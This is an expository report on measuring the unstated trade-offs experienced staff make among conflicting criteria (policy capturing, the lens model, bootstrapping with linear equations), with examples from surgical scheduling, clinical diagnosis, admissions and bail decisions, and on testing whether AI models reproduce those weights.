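# Whether AI models can reproduce the unstated trade-offs experienced staff make among conflicting criteria

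## The question and how a trade-off is measured

Many jobs consist largely of decisions in which legitimate goals conflict. A magistrate setting bail, a charge nurse dividing patients among the nurses on a shift, and a loan officer deciding on applications each give up something on one goal to gain on another. People who have done such work for years make these trade-offs quickly and fairly consistently, yet they often cannot say how much weight they give each goal. Psychologists have tried since the 1950s to estimate these weights from the decisions themselves. The weights now also matter because computer models advise on many of the same decisions or make them outright. Some of these models were trained on records of what staff decided. Others are language models, general systems trained on text, which are told to decide as a nurse or an editor would. Either kind may reproduce the staff's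 trade-offs, or it may follow one goal and neglect the rest, and in most ordinary cases it is hard to tell which.

### A surgical waiting list

Mos, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *They Are Not Going to Be Happy*, studied how four surgical departments of a Dutch academic hospital choose which patient to operate on next. They interviewed six physicians and spent 18 hours watching planners, typically administrative staff without medical training, schedule operations. Physicians give every patient a letter from A (most urgent) to K (least urgent), and each letter stands for a recommended time frame. In principle, a planner could sort the list by letter, then by date of application, and schedule the patient at the top.

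Planners start that way. One sorted the list like this, read it from the top, and then picked a patient from around the middle for a free 60-minute slot. The choice is harder when an emergency takes over an operating room and a scheduled patient has to be postponed. The planner then has to weigh keeping the patient with the more urgent letter against being fair to one whose operation the hospital has already cancelled. "It matters how many times a patient has been canceled for surgery," one planner explained, adding that a previously cancelled patient goes ahead of a more urgent one. But in a session in March 2025, a planner postponed a patient who had already lost one date and promised a new one soon. Minutes later another emergency arrived, and the patient lost the new date too.

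Hospitals in several countries have tried to address this by writing a longer rule. *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring* describes scoring systems that add up points for clinical factors, with weights set in consultation with clinicians, and formulas in which waiting time itself raises a patient's priority. Both approaches require someone to supply a number for each consideration. The Dutch planners had no fixed numbers to offer. Mos and colleagues note that the relative weight of urgency, past cancellations and length of operation may vary. The letter codes are also unreliable. One physician, who usually picks six weeks, complained that the codes hardly ever fit. Another admitted that wanting to help a particular patient sometimes leads to a higher score.

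Some of the planners' reasons would never appear in a written rule. One planner said that frequent callers often get an earlier date so that the office is done with them. A model that copied these planners faithfully would copy that too, so it could match staff closely without scheduling well. The study is also small, and it included three of its four departments because their waits were longer than the letters implied. Other departments may follow the letters more closely.

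### Terms

A *criterion* is a consideration that staff weigh, such as clinical urgency or fairness to patients who have lost a date before. A *cue* is an observable fact about a case that bears on one or more criteria, such as the letter, the count of past cancellations, or the expected length of the operation. The same cue can support opposite decisions. Planners in the Dutch hospital avoided postponing long operations because they are hard to rebook, but a physician who also did planning preferred to postpone a long one because that disappoints one patient instead of four.

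An *outcome* is what later happens or turns out to be true in the case, such as whether a postponed patient got worse. It provides a standard for checking a judgment. Many trade-offs have no such standard. For example, no later fact shows whether a planner gave fairness the right weight.

Judgment research uses the word "criterion" differently from this report. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) follows the field's usual practice and uses it for what a person tries to predict, such as tomorrow's temperature or a student's later grades. This report always calls that the outcome and uses "criterion" only for something that staff weigh.

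A *weight* is how much a decision changes when one cue or criterion changes and the others stay fixed. A *decision policy* is the rule, usually unstated, by which a person, an institution or a model turns cues into decisions. The rule is *compensatory* if strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, as when enough past cancellations put a patient ahead of someone more urgent. It is *non-compensatory* if one criterion can settle the decision whatever the others are, as when a planner never puts anyone ahead of a patient with an A.

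Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, apply a numerical test for non-compensatory weights. When the weights are ranked from largest to smallest, each must exceed the sum of those after it. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 pass, since 8 is more than 7, 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1, but weights of 4, 3 and 2 fail because 4 is less than 5. The test suits criteria that are either present or absent. On a continuous scale, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also pass, but a large enough lead on the lighter criterion still decides the case, so the rule is compensatory in practice.

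*Collapse* means that a model's decisions follow one criterion where the staff's decisions depend on several. A scheduling model that ranked patients by letter alone would be a collapsed copy of the Dutch planners. The same model would be an accurate copy if the planners had also ranked by letter alone, so identifying collapse requires comparing the model's decisions with the staff's.

### Recovering weights from decisions

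The usual way to estimate a decision policy is *policy capturing*, in which a researcher collects many decisions by the same person and fits a regression to them. The cases can be real files, or short written cases that differ only in the facts under study. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) calls the written cases "paper patients" and reports a check on whether doctors judge them like real ones. Physicians judged the severity of disease in rheumatology clinics and some weeks later judged the same findings on paper. In a typical result, the two sets of judgments correlated at 0.9. The match for ear infections was reasonable but looser.

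Next the researcher turns each case into numbers. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, required that every case have a value on the same list of variables and that each variable's values can at least be ranked from less to more. A factor missing from the list can't be given any weight, even if it strongly influenced the decision. For example, one Dutch planner tried to find an early date for patients who cried on the telephone, but a data set of letters, dates and durations would not show who had cried.

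The staff member then decides every case, by a rating or by a choice between two cases, and ideally meets some cases twice, so that the researcher can see how far the person agrees with himself or herself. For ratings the regression has this form:

decision = b₀ + b₁·X₁ + b₂·X₂ + … + b_k·X_k + error

The X's are the cues, and the b's are their weights. Fitting the equation finds the b's that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual decisions. For choices between two cases, researchers fit a related equation, logistic regression, to the differences between the cases.

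Suppose a planner rates the priority of 80 invented patients from 0 to 100, and the regression gives 4 points for each letter closer to A and 10 points for each past cancellation. One cancellation is then worth two and a half letters. The planner never stated that trade-off and might well deny it. To compare cues on different scales, researchers usually convert them to standard units, so that each weight gives the effect of a typical difference between cases. These weights depend on the set of cases, so a cue that hardly varies within the set will look unimportant.

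A regression can fit by luck, particularly with many cues and few cases, so it should be checked on cases not used to fit it. In rheumatology, Kirwan and colleagues report, fitted equations explained 88% of the variance in doctors' judgments of new patients. The weights the doctors stated explained 34%, even though they stated them after making all their judgments. Two rheumatologists who shared the care of patients held similar beliefs about how they judged, but their fitted equations had little in common. One equation gave great weight to the patient's own overall assessment, and the other gave it none. Two other doctors described how they diagnose ear infections from the look of the eardrum. Their descriptions implied that they would agree in over 80% of cases, while their fitted equations implied agreement in 58%.

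These results are much of the reason for calling the trade-offs unstated. The doctors had fairly stable policies but described them poorly. The same review offers some evidence that a policy can still pass from one person to another. Over six months, a trainee in general practice shifted her policy until it was close to her trainer's. In another case, two clinicians who wanted to coordinate their judgments spent an hour discussing individual cases, and the correlation between their judgments barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. It rose to 0.76 after they spent an hour with graphs of each other's fitted weights.

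Weights are harder to determine when cues are correlated. If urgent patients also tend to have long operations, many combinations of weights on urgency and length will fit the judgments almost equally well. Hoffman gives an example with two cues that correlate with each other at about 0.71. The first gets a weight of 0.80, and the second gets −0.57 even though it has no correlation with the judgments. Hoffman regarded the −0.57 as an artefact and proposed a different index, the cue's weight times its correlation with the judgments, divided by the share of variance explained. That index gives the second cue zero. But a judge who really did subtract the second cue from the first in those proportions would produce exactly the same correlations, so the index would also give zero to a cue that changed the decisions. The ordinary regression weight is the better guide to trade-offs because it measures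 the effect of one cue with the others held fixed.

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing cases in which the cues vary independently, but these cases are less realistic. Brunswik, whose scheme for studying judgment comes next, held that cases should resemble those the person meets at work, including the correlations between cues. A planner who has never seen certain combinations of cues may handle them oddly.

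### What a weight does not show

A fitted equation describes behaviour without showing that the planner added anything up. Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to make this point. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is correct but does not specify the structure. Likewise, an equation can predict every judgment and still leave open how the person arrived at them. Two equations that look quite different can also give identical predictions. For positive values, X + Y equals the square root of X² + 2XY + Y².

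One of Hoffman's examples is a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist gave a long account of the method, in which some scores counted only in pairs and others only at the extremes. An equation built to follow this account correlated 0.88 with the actual ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. Hoffman suspected that people like to think they are more complex than they are, but conceded that the sample was one person.

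It is no safer to infer the opposite, that the psychologist was just adding. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, used invented data to show that a wrong model can correlate more highly with judgments than the right one. The regression also assumes the same weights for every case, which Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge as a weakness. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, add that it doesn't explain how people learn their weights. They also discuss an older objection, that regression leaves out the order in which people look at cues and when they stop looking.

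To match a planner, a model has to make the same decisions, but it need not reason in the same way. Differences in reasoning still matter in practice, because two rules that agree on ordinary cases can lead to different decisions on unusual ones.

### The lens model

Policy capturing describes how a person uses cues to reach a judgment. The *lens model* also describes how the same cues relate to the actual outcome. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, developed it from his colleague Fritz Heider's analogy that people perceive a distant object only through imperfect cues, as if through a lens. Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical work in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists judged the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their judgments with the patients' scores on an IQ test. Kaufmann and colleagues report a median correlation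 of 0.47 across the ten psychologists.

A single correlation gives no hint of where the judge went wrong. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, list a study in which three pathologists graded the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their grades and the patients' actual survival was −0.001. Perhaps the pathologists weighted the features of the slides badly, or perhaps the slides held little information about survival. To separate such explanations, researchers fit two regressions on the same cues, one to the outcomes and one to the judgments, and use an equation that dates from 1964:

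r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 when the judge's weights stand in the same proportions as the best weights for predicting the outcome.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcome.
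- R_s is the judge's consistency: how closely the judgments follow the judge's own fitted weighted sum.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge makes good use of something that the cue list, or the straight-line form of the equation, has missed.

A judge with G = 0.9, R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0 has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. Perfect weights would raise it to 0.56, and perfect consistency with the old weights would raise it to 0.63. *Bootstrapping*, which replaces a judge with an equation fitted to that judge's own decisions, relies on this second gain. With both improvements, achievement would reach 0.7, the most the cues support. If C were 0.2 and the other values were unchanged, the second half of the equation would add 0.2 × 0.714 × 0.6, about 0.086, to the original 0.504, and achievement would be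 0.59.

The name "consistency" for R_s is slightly misleading, because R_s falls both when a judge is erratic and when a judge steadily applies a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores, then repeated the ratings several days later. For one judge, the weighted sum accounted for practically all the variance except that due to the judge's own unsteadiness. For the other, about 18% of the variance remained unexplained after allowing for unsteadiness, so that judge was regularly doing something the equation did not include.

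Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering nearly 320,000 judgments. Achievement averaged 0.55, G (the matching of weights) 0.81, R_e 0.79, R_s 0.80 and C only 0.05. Weighted sums therefore capture a large part of how people judge. In settings with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, and G was lower, at 0.68 against 0.83. The experts' tasks were also somewhat less predictable from the listed cues, which complicates the comparison, but a plausible explanation is that experts use information that researchers did not think to code. If so, a model that receives only the coded cues cannot learn that part of the experts' policy.

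When a trade-off has no outcome, the equation still works if the staff's decisions are used instead. Hammond and others did something similar in the 1960s with pairs of people in conflict, treating one person's judgments as the target for the other's. R_e then measures how consistent the staff are, R_s measures how consistent the model is, and G measures how closely their two fitted policies match. C reflects anything the staff and model share that is outside the cue list.

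### How agreement hides collapse

The simplest way to compare a model with staff is to count how often they choose the same case. Suppose staff score each case on two criteria, both standardised and normally distributed, and weight them 0.6 and 0.4. A model uses only the first criterion, so it makes no trade-off at all. How often will it agree with staff about which of two random cases should come first?

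The answer depends on r, the correlation between the staff's score and the model's score:

r = (0.6 + 0.4ρ) / √(0.52 + 0.48ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two criteria. Agreement on pairs is then 1 − arccos(r)/π. One can picture the reason. Represent the two scores as two directions on a flat sheet with an angle of arccos(r) between them, and the difference between two random cases as an arrow that is equally likely to point anywhere. Staff and model disagree only when the arrow falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. Together the wedges take up a share of arccos(r)/π of the full circle.

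*CL*, a set of teaching notes from East Carolina University, gives the formula in the equivalent form arcsin(r)/π + 0.5 and credits it to the psychologist William Dunlap. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) defines the same quantity as the probability that two random individuals rank in the same order on both variables. In its example, a correlation of 0.40 between the heights of fathers and sons means that the taller of two fathers has a 63% chance of having the taller son.

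For the collapsed model the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between staff and model scores | Agreement on all pairs | Share of pairs in which the criteria conflict | Agreement on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 92% | 20% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.83 | 81% | 50% | 63% |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 77% | 67% | 66% |

A model that ignores a criterion carrying 40% of the weight can thus agree with staff 92% of the time. The last two columns show why. When one case is better on both criteria, staff and model must choose alike, because any positive weights lead to the same choice. All the disagreements are on pairs where the criteria conflict, and on those the model does only moderately better than chance. A high correlation between the criteria makes such pairs rare but doesn't improve the model's choices on them.

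Real staff are also inconsistent, which narrows the gap further. If their decisions correlate at 0.8 with their own policy, the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, a model with the right weights would agree with them on 79.5% of pairs. With criteria that correlate at 0.8, the collapsed model would agree on 78.2%. A test on 300 pairs has a sampling error of more than 2 percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish a perfect copy of the policy from a model that omits one of the two criteria.

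In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory settings had uncorrelated cues, but none of the field settings did. Models learn from field records, and where the cues in those records mostly point the same way, agreement is least informative. In decision analysis, *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* works out how much wrong weights matter in the reverse situation, where the options' attributes are negatively correlated. This is often the case when every remaining option is good at something and bad at something else.

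The matching index G has the same problem. In the example, neither the staff's scores nor the model's contain noise, so G is the correlation between them, which is 0.97 even though the model ignores one criterion. A regression of the model's scores on both criteria would show this, giving weights of 1 and 0 where the staff have 0.6 and 0.4. The regression is less precise with noisy data, because a correlation of 0.8 between two criteria makes the uncertainty around each weight about 1.7 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

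### Three tests

Comparing a model with experienced staff therefore takes three measurements, which can give different answers.

**Agreement** is how often the model and staff make the same decision, or how closely their ratings correlate. Interpreting it requires a ceiling, which is how often staff agree with one another or with their own earlier decisions, and a floor, which is the agreement with staff that a rule using only the strongest criterion would reach on the same cases. If staff repeat their own choices 80% of the time, a model that matches them 80% of the time may be as close as anyone can get.

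**Match of weights** is how closely the relative importance the model gives each criterion matches the importance staff give it. Researchers fit the same regression to both sets of decisions and compare the weights one by one, or they change a single fact in a case and record how much each decision changes. Weights that staff state in an interview can't replace these measurements, because the rheumatologists' stated weights predicted their judgments badly. Averaging across staff can also mislead, since pooled weights for the two rheumatologists who shared patients would match neither doctor.

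Measuring **behaviour when criteria conflict** requires cases in which one option is better on one criterion and worse on another, scored separately from the rest. On the waiting list, for example, one patient might have a more urgent letter and no cancellations, while another has a less urgent letter and three cancellations. Researchers can vary the size of the conflict in steps to find the point at which staff switch from one patient to the other, which shows how many cancellations they treat as outweighing a given difference in urgency. A model that has collapsed to a single criterion will not switch at all. A model with roughly the right weights on average can still fail if, in extreme cases, staff let one criterion decide regardless of the other and the model keeps weighing both. Ordinary records may contain few cases of conflict, in which case researchers have to write them.

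## Clinicians and admissions staff replaced by equations fitted to their own judgments

Bootstrapping, which replaces a judge with an equation fitted to that judge's own decisions, was an early attempt to hand the work of experienced staff to a model. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using linear equations to work out what corn judges had in mind. By 1971 psychologists had tried replacing clinicians and a university admissions committee, and both times the equation predicted outcomes better than the people it copied. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the admissions equation had extracted the committee's real policy and discarded its lapses, but he largely withdrew that argument a year later.

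### Clinicians reading a personality test

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists with varying amounts of experience. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic after reading their scores on the 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, against which the ratings could be checked. Clinicians of the time believed that patterns across the scores distinguished psychosis from neurosis, which implied that a weighted sum of the scores would be a poor substitute for a clinician's judgment.

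Goldberg regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's predictions correlated 0.31. Of the 29 equations, 25 did better than the clinician they were based on. Equations fitted to about 86 profiles still beat the clinicians in 72% of comparisons on the 775 profiles not used for fitting.

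The gain was small, though, and better predictions were possible. The most accurate clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with the diagnoses. A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, and a formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others, all with the same weight, reached 0.44. The typical equation correlated 0.77 with its clinician's ratings, which means the two agreed on about 78% of pairs of patients, by the formula in the previous section.

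### An admissions committee

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes Dawes's study of graduate admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's ratings, made when the students applied, correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. An equation fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25, using only the applicant's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. A regression fitted to the faculty ratings, using the same three measures, reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it.

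The committee's correlation of 0.19 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −0.24 to 0.56, because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The sample also included only students the committee had admitted, so the correlation does not measure how well it distinguished them from the applicants it rejected.

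Committee members presumably looked for qualities beyond the three cues. Dawes (1971), in *A case study of graduate admissions*, objected that the committee "does not know what they are (except perhaps on a vague verbal level)" and had no way of assessing them. Two of the three cues alone each predicted better than the committee did, so Dawes concluded that trying to judge these other qualities made its decisions worse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few students, and it relies on faculty ratings as the measure of success. The University of Oregon now encourages its graduate programmes to review each applicant as a whole person, saying that quantitative measures alone may not predict success accurately.

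### What the equation gains and what it loses

The lens equation explains how a model fitted to a person's judgments can outperform that person. The model applies the judge's weights identically every time, so R_s becomes 1. For the judge in the previous section's example, with G = 0.9, R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0, that alone raises achievement from 0.504 to 0.63.

When R_s is 1, the second half of the lens equation drops out, because it is multiplied by √(1−R_s²). Anything the judge knew that the weighted sum could not express goes with it. Goldberg writes the difference between equation and judge as:

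gain = G·R_e·(1−R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

In the example, the equation gains 0.126 from consistency, more than the 0.086 the judge gains from a C of 0.2. The judge would beat the equation if C were above about 0.29. A more consistent judge needs less extra knowledge to do so, and with R_s at 0.9, the break-even C falls to about 0.20.

Goldberg's clinicians had some useful knowledge that their equations missed. On average, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s (consistency) was 0.77 and C (the unmodelled knowledge) was 0.08. At these values, the equations' perfect consistency raised their correlation with the actual diagnoses by about 0.07, but losing the unmodelled knowledge cancelled more than half of that gain. In one of the seven groups of patients, C averaged 0.19, and the clinicians were more accurate than their equations, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.13.

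Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for an equation fitted to them. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting an equation could remove little more, and it still discarded the panel's unmodelled knowledge. A hospital that could get several opinions on every patient would have done slightly better by averaging them than by using an equation fitted to them.

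Part of C may reflect how the researcher coded the cues. In a 1976 study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers judged from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their equations 72%, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own equation. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the equations. After that, 72% of the equations were more accurate than their officers, which suggests that at least part of the officers' apparent advantage came from how the ratios had been scaled. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time, more often than the average officer or the average equation.

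An equation fitted to experts' judgments can remove their inconsistency but can't correct bad weights. The three pathologists described in the previous section gave severity ratings for Hodgkin's disease that had no correlation with survival. Dawes reports that the features they had coded from the slides did predict survival once a regression chose the weights, so they had found useful information but combined it poorly. An equation fitted to their ratings was no improvement, with a gain of −0.01 according to Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. Where outcomes are known, it makes more sense to fit the weights to them, as researchers have since tried with language models that grade written answers.

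### Random weights

In 1971 Dawes explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg had. He argued that staff apply valid principles poorly because they get tired or bored or have just read an unusually strong application, while the equation keeps the principles without these lapses. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he quotes this explanation and adds, "I was wrong." Nobody had checked whether the weights needed to come from an expert.

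Dawes asked a research assistant to test equations with random weights. The assistant drew each cue's weight from a normal distribution and ignored any minus sign. Dawes had already scaled the cues so that each should correlate positively with the outcome, which left only the sizes of the weights random. They built 10,000 such equations for each data set. Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes's 1979 article reprints it. The figures below are average correlations with the outcome.

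| Prediction | Judges | Equations fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, by the Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

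Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights in two rows and clearly better in the other two. Equal weights beat both in every row. They are bound to beat the average random set, because averaging many random sets gives an equally weighted sum, and averaging predictors that all point the right way gives a better prediction than the individual predictors do on average. Equal weights also beat regression in three rows. Dawes attributes this to small samples, since regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per cue for its weights to be reliable enough to use.

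The first row, with 861 patients, is an exception: regression did much better than equal weights on all 11 scores. But the simple formula mentioned earlier, which weights five scores equally and ignores the other six, came within 0.02 of regression. Choosing the right scores and signs mattered much more here than fine-tuning the weights.

### The flat maximum

Dawes's explanation is that prediction has a *flat maximum*, meaning that accuracy hardly changes as the weights move away from the best ones. In the simplest case, a single cue has correlation r with the outcome, and both are in standard units. The best weight is then r, and a weight that is off by c gives a mean squared error of 1 − r² + c². Because the added error is c², a small mistake in the weight adds very little. With r = 0.7, the smallest possible error is 0.51, which rises to 0.52 if the weight is off by 0.1 and to 0.60 if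 it is off by 0.3.

With two cues the question becomes one of trade-offs. Suppose the best prediction gives the first cue twice the weight of the second, and that this prediction correlates 0.70 with the outcome. Other weights give these correlations:

| Weights on first and second cue | Cues uncorrelated | Cues correlate at 0.5 | Cues correlate at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
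| 1 and 1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

In the middle column, reversing the trade-off lowers the correlation by only 0.05, and ignoring the second cue lowers it by 0.04. With a few hundred cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance. In the last column, where cases that are strong on one cue tend to be weak on the other, reversing the weights halves the correlation. Dawes does state that the cues must not be negatively correlated, but this condition matters more for trade-offs than for forecasting grades, because staff face a trade-off exactly when the criteria conflict.

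An equation's success in predicting outcomes is therefore poor evidence that it has recovered anyone's weights. A close fit to the staff's own judgments is not much better evidence, as the waiting-list example showed. Dawes similarly concluded in 1972 that linear equations are useful for prediction but poor accounts of human judgment, because they fit the data too easily. A researcher can still recover the weights, but only by examining the fitted weights and how precise they are.

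Equal weights are not good enough for every decision, but they helped Denver choose a police handgun bullet. In 1974 the city's police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. This gave three criteria: stopping an armed person, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each one. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. The city adopted the bullet with the highest score, which was better at stopping people and less likely to cause injury than the one then in use.

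Any positive weights would have favoured the winner over the old bullet. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that eight bullets were on the frontier, meaning that no other bullet was better on stopping power or harm without being worse on the other. The choice among those eight depended on the weights. No later fact could show that the policymakers should have valued stopping power and safety equally, whereas later grades can show that a forecast was wrong.

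### The averages across many studies

Two meta-analyses show how typical these cases are. In Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, judges' achievement averaged 0.55, while the expected achievement of an equation fitted to them, G × R_e, averaged 0.64. The version published in 2008 covers a slightly different collection, 249 settings from 86 papers. Kaufmann and colleagues analysed 49 tasks from 31 studies and left out any in which judges got continuing feedback or a chance to learn, since people at work seldom get either. They report each value twice, once corrected only for differences in sample size and once also corrected for measurement error and other "artefacts" of study design.

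| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, before correction | Kaufmann and colleagues, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' achievement (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching of weights (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Predictability of the outcome (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Judges' consistency (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Equation's achievement (G × R_e) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

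Kaufmann and colleagues report a gain from bootstrapping of 0.07 before correction, close to the 0.09 in the other collection. After correction they report 0.23 and argue that earlier reviews underestimated the method. But they got 0.23 by subtracting the judges' uncorrected achievement (0.39) from the equations' corrected achievement (0.62). Subtracting the judges' corrected achievement (0.45) instead gives a gain of 0.17. In business, the same change turns a reported gain of 0.02 into a loss of 0.03.

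The corrections are also open to question. Many studies did not report how reliable their judges were, so Kaufmann and colleagues used averages from elsewhere or assumed a value of 0.90. Some corrected correlations came out above 1, which is impossible. The correction to G has a more basic problem. As Dawes pointed out in 1972, random error in a person's judgments shrinks all the fitted weights by the same proportion on average, which leaves their ratios unchanged. Error does lower G somewhat by making the estimated ratios less precise, but it is hard to say how much G should be raised to compensate. A hospital deciding whether to use an equation would be safer expecting a gain of 0.07 to 0.09.

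Both collections provide weak evidence about C, the best indication of what an equation leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded it because it is usually small. Many experiments did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those, which pulls their average of 0.05 towards zero. Their breakdown suggests that C depends on the kind of task. It averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values, and 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, as a nurse or an editor normally does.

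The gain also varies widely between studies. Kaufmann and Wittmann list an improvement of 0.06 for Dawes's committee, but insurance managers choosing salesmen beat their equations by 0.08, general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant beat theirs by 0.05, and clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests beat theirs by about 0.15. Equations had a larger advantage when the outcome was an objective fact than when it was a test score or another person's opinion. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear sign that the gain depended on whether the judges were experts or novices.

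### The same patients, judged twice

The weights depend on the question as well as the judge, although bootstrapping treats them as a stable property of the judge. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018) shows this with 28 general practitioners in Ireland, who were sent a booklet about "James", a fictional 45-year-old factory worker with chronic low back pain. James's history stayed the same, but his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain varied across 34 pages. On each page, the doctor rated the current severity of the case and the risk of future disability.

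When judging present severity, half the doctors gave the most weight to pain, 36% to mobility and none to motivation. When judging future disability, 39% gave the most weight to motivation, and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the other four cues. The doctors also disagreed more about future disability than about present severity. Nine relied mainly on mobility and pain, and the other 19 on motivation, self-esteem and, to a lesser extent, sleep.

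One doctor's severity ratings drew on all five cues, with 34% of the weight on sleep, 21% on mobility, 18% on self-esteem, 14% on pain and 13% on motivation. When judging the same patients' risk of disability, that doctor put 93% of the weight on motivation. Thirty-four cases are few for estimating five weights, so small differences between doctors mean little, but a change this large is hard to attribute to chance. Careless rating doesn't explain it either, because the weighted sum explained 95% of the variance in the disability ratings, more than for any other doctor.

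The equal weights that worked so well for Dawes would suit only this doctor's severity judgments. If the five cues were uncorrelated, an equally weighted sum would correlate about 0.94 with the doctor's severity policy and 0.48 with the disability policy. The doctor's own severity equation would correlate only about 0.30 with the disability policy. A model of the disability ratings that used motivation almost alone would not have collapsed in the sense used here, because the doctor also relied almost entirely on motivation. Dwyer and colleagues did not assess whether the doctors were right to rely on motivation, because there was no accepted standard for weighting the cues.

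## Bail judges and magistrates: experts who may use only one or two cues

Other experts may also decide on one or two cues, like the Irish doctor who judged future disability almost entirely by motivation. Bail is a good case to examine because the goals conflict. A judge has to balance the liberty of someone not yet convicted against the risk that the person will miss the trial or commit another offence.

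### Paper cases and real hearings

Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, studied felony bail in San Diego in two ways. First, they gave each of 18 judges eight invented robbery cases. Four facts varied across the cases: the defendant's prior record, the defendant's local ties (a job, family, years of residence), the district attorney's bail request, and the defence attorney's bail request.

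In cases presented on paper, local ties mattered most. Judges set bail at about $2,800 on average for defendants with weak ties and $1,700 for those with strong ties. A prior felony record added roughly $600. Raising the district attorney's request from around $1,600 to around $6,250 added $1,000, and the defence attorney's request had no reliable effect. The judges seemed to be trading off three considerations in a sensible way, since someone with a job and family nearby has less reason to flee.

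Observers then sat in on real hearings before five of the same judges and recorded 106 cases. A regression on five cues (the same four plus the severity of the crime) explained 80% of the variance in bail, and 94% once the researchers removed four murder cases. The district attorney's request had by far the most weight. The defence attorney's request had some, and severity had a little without the murder cases. Prior record added nothing, and neither did local ties, which had mattered most in the written cases.

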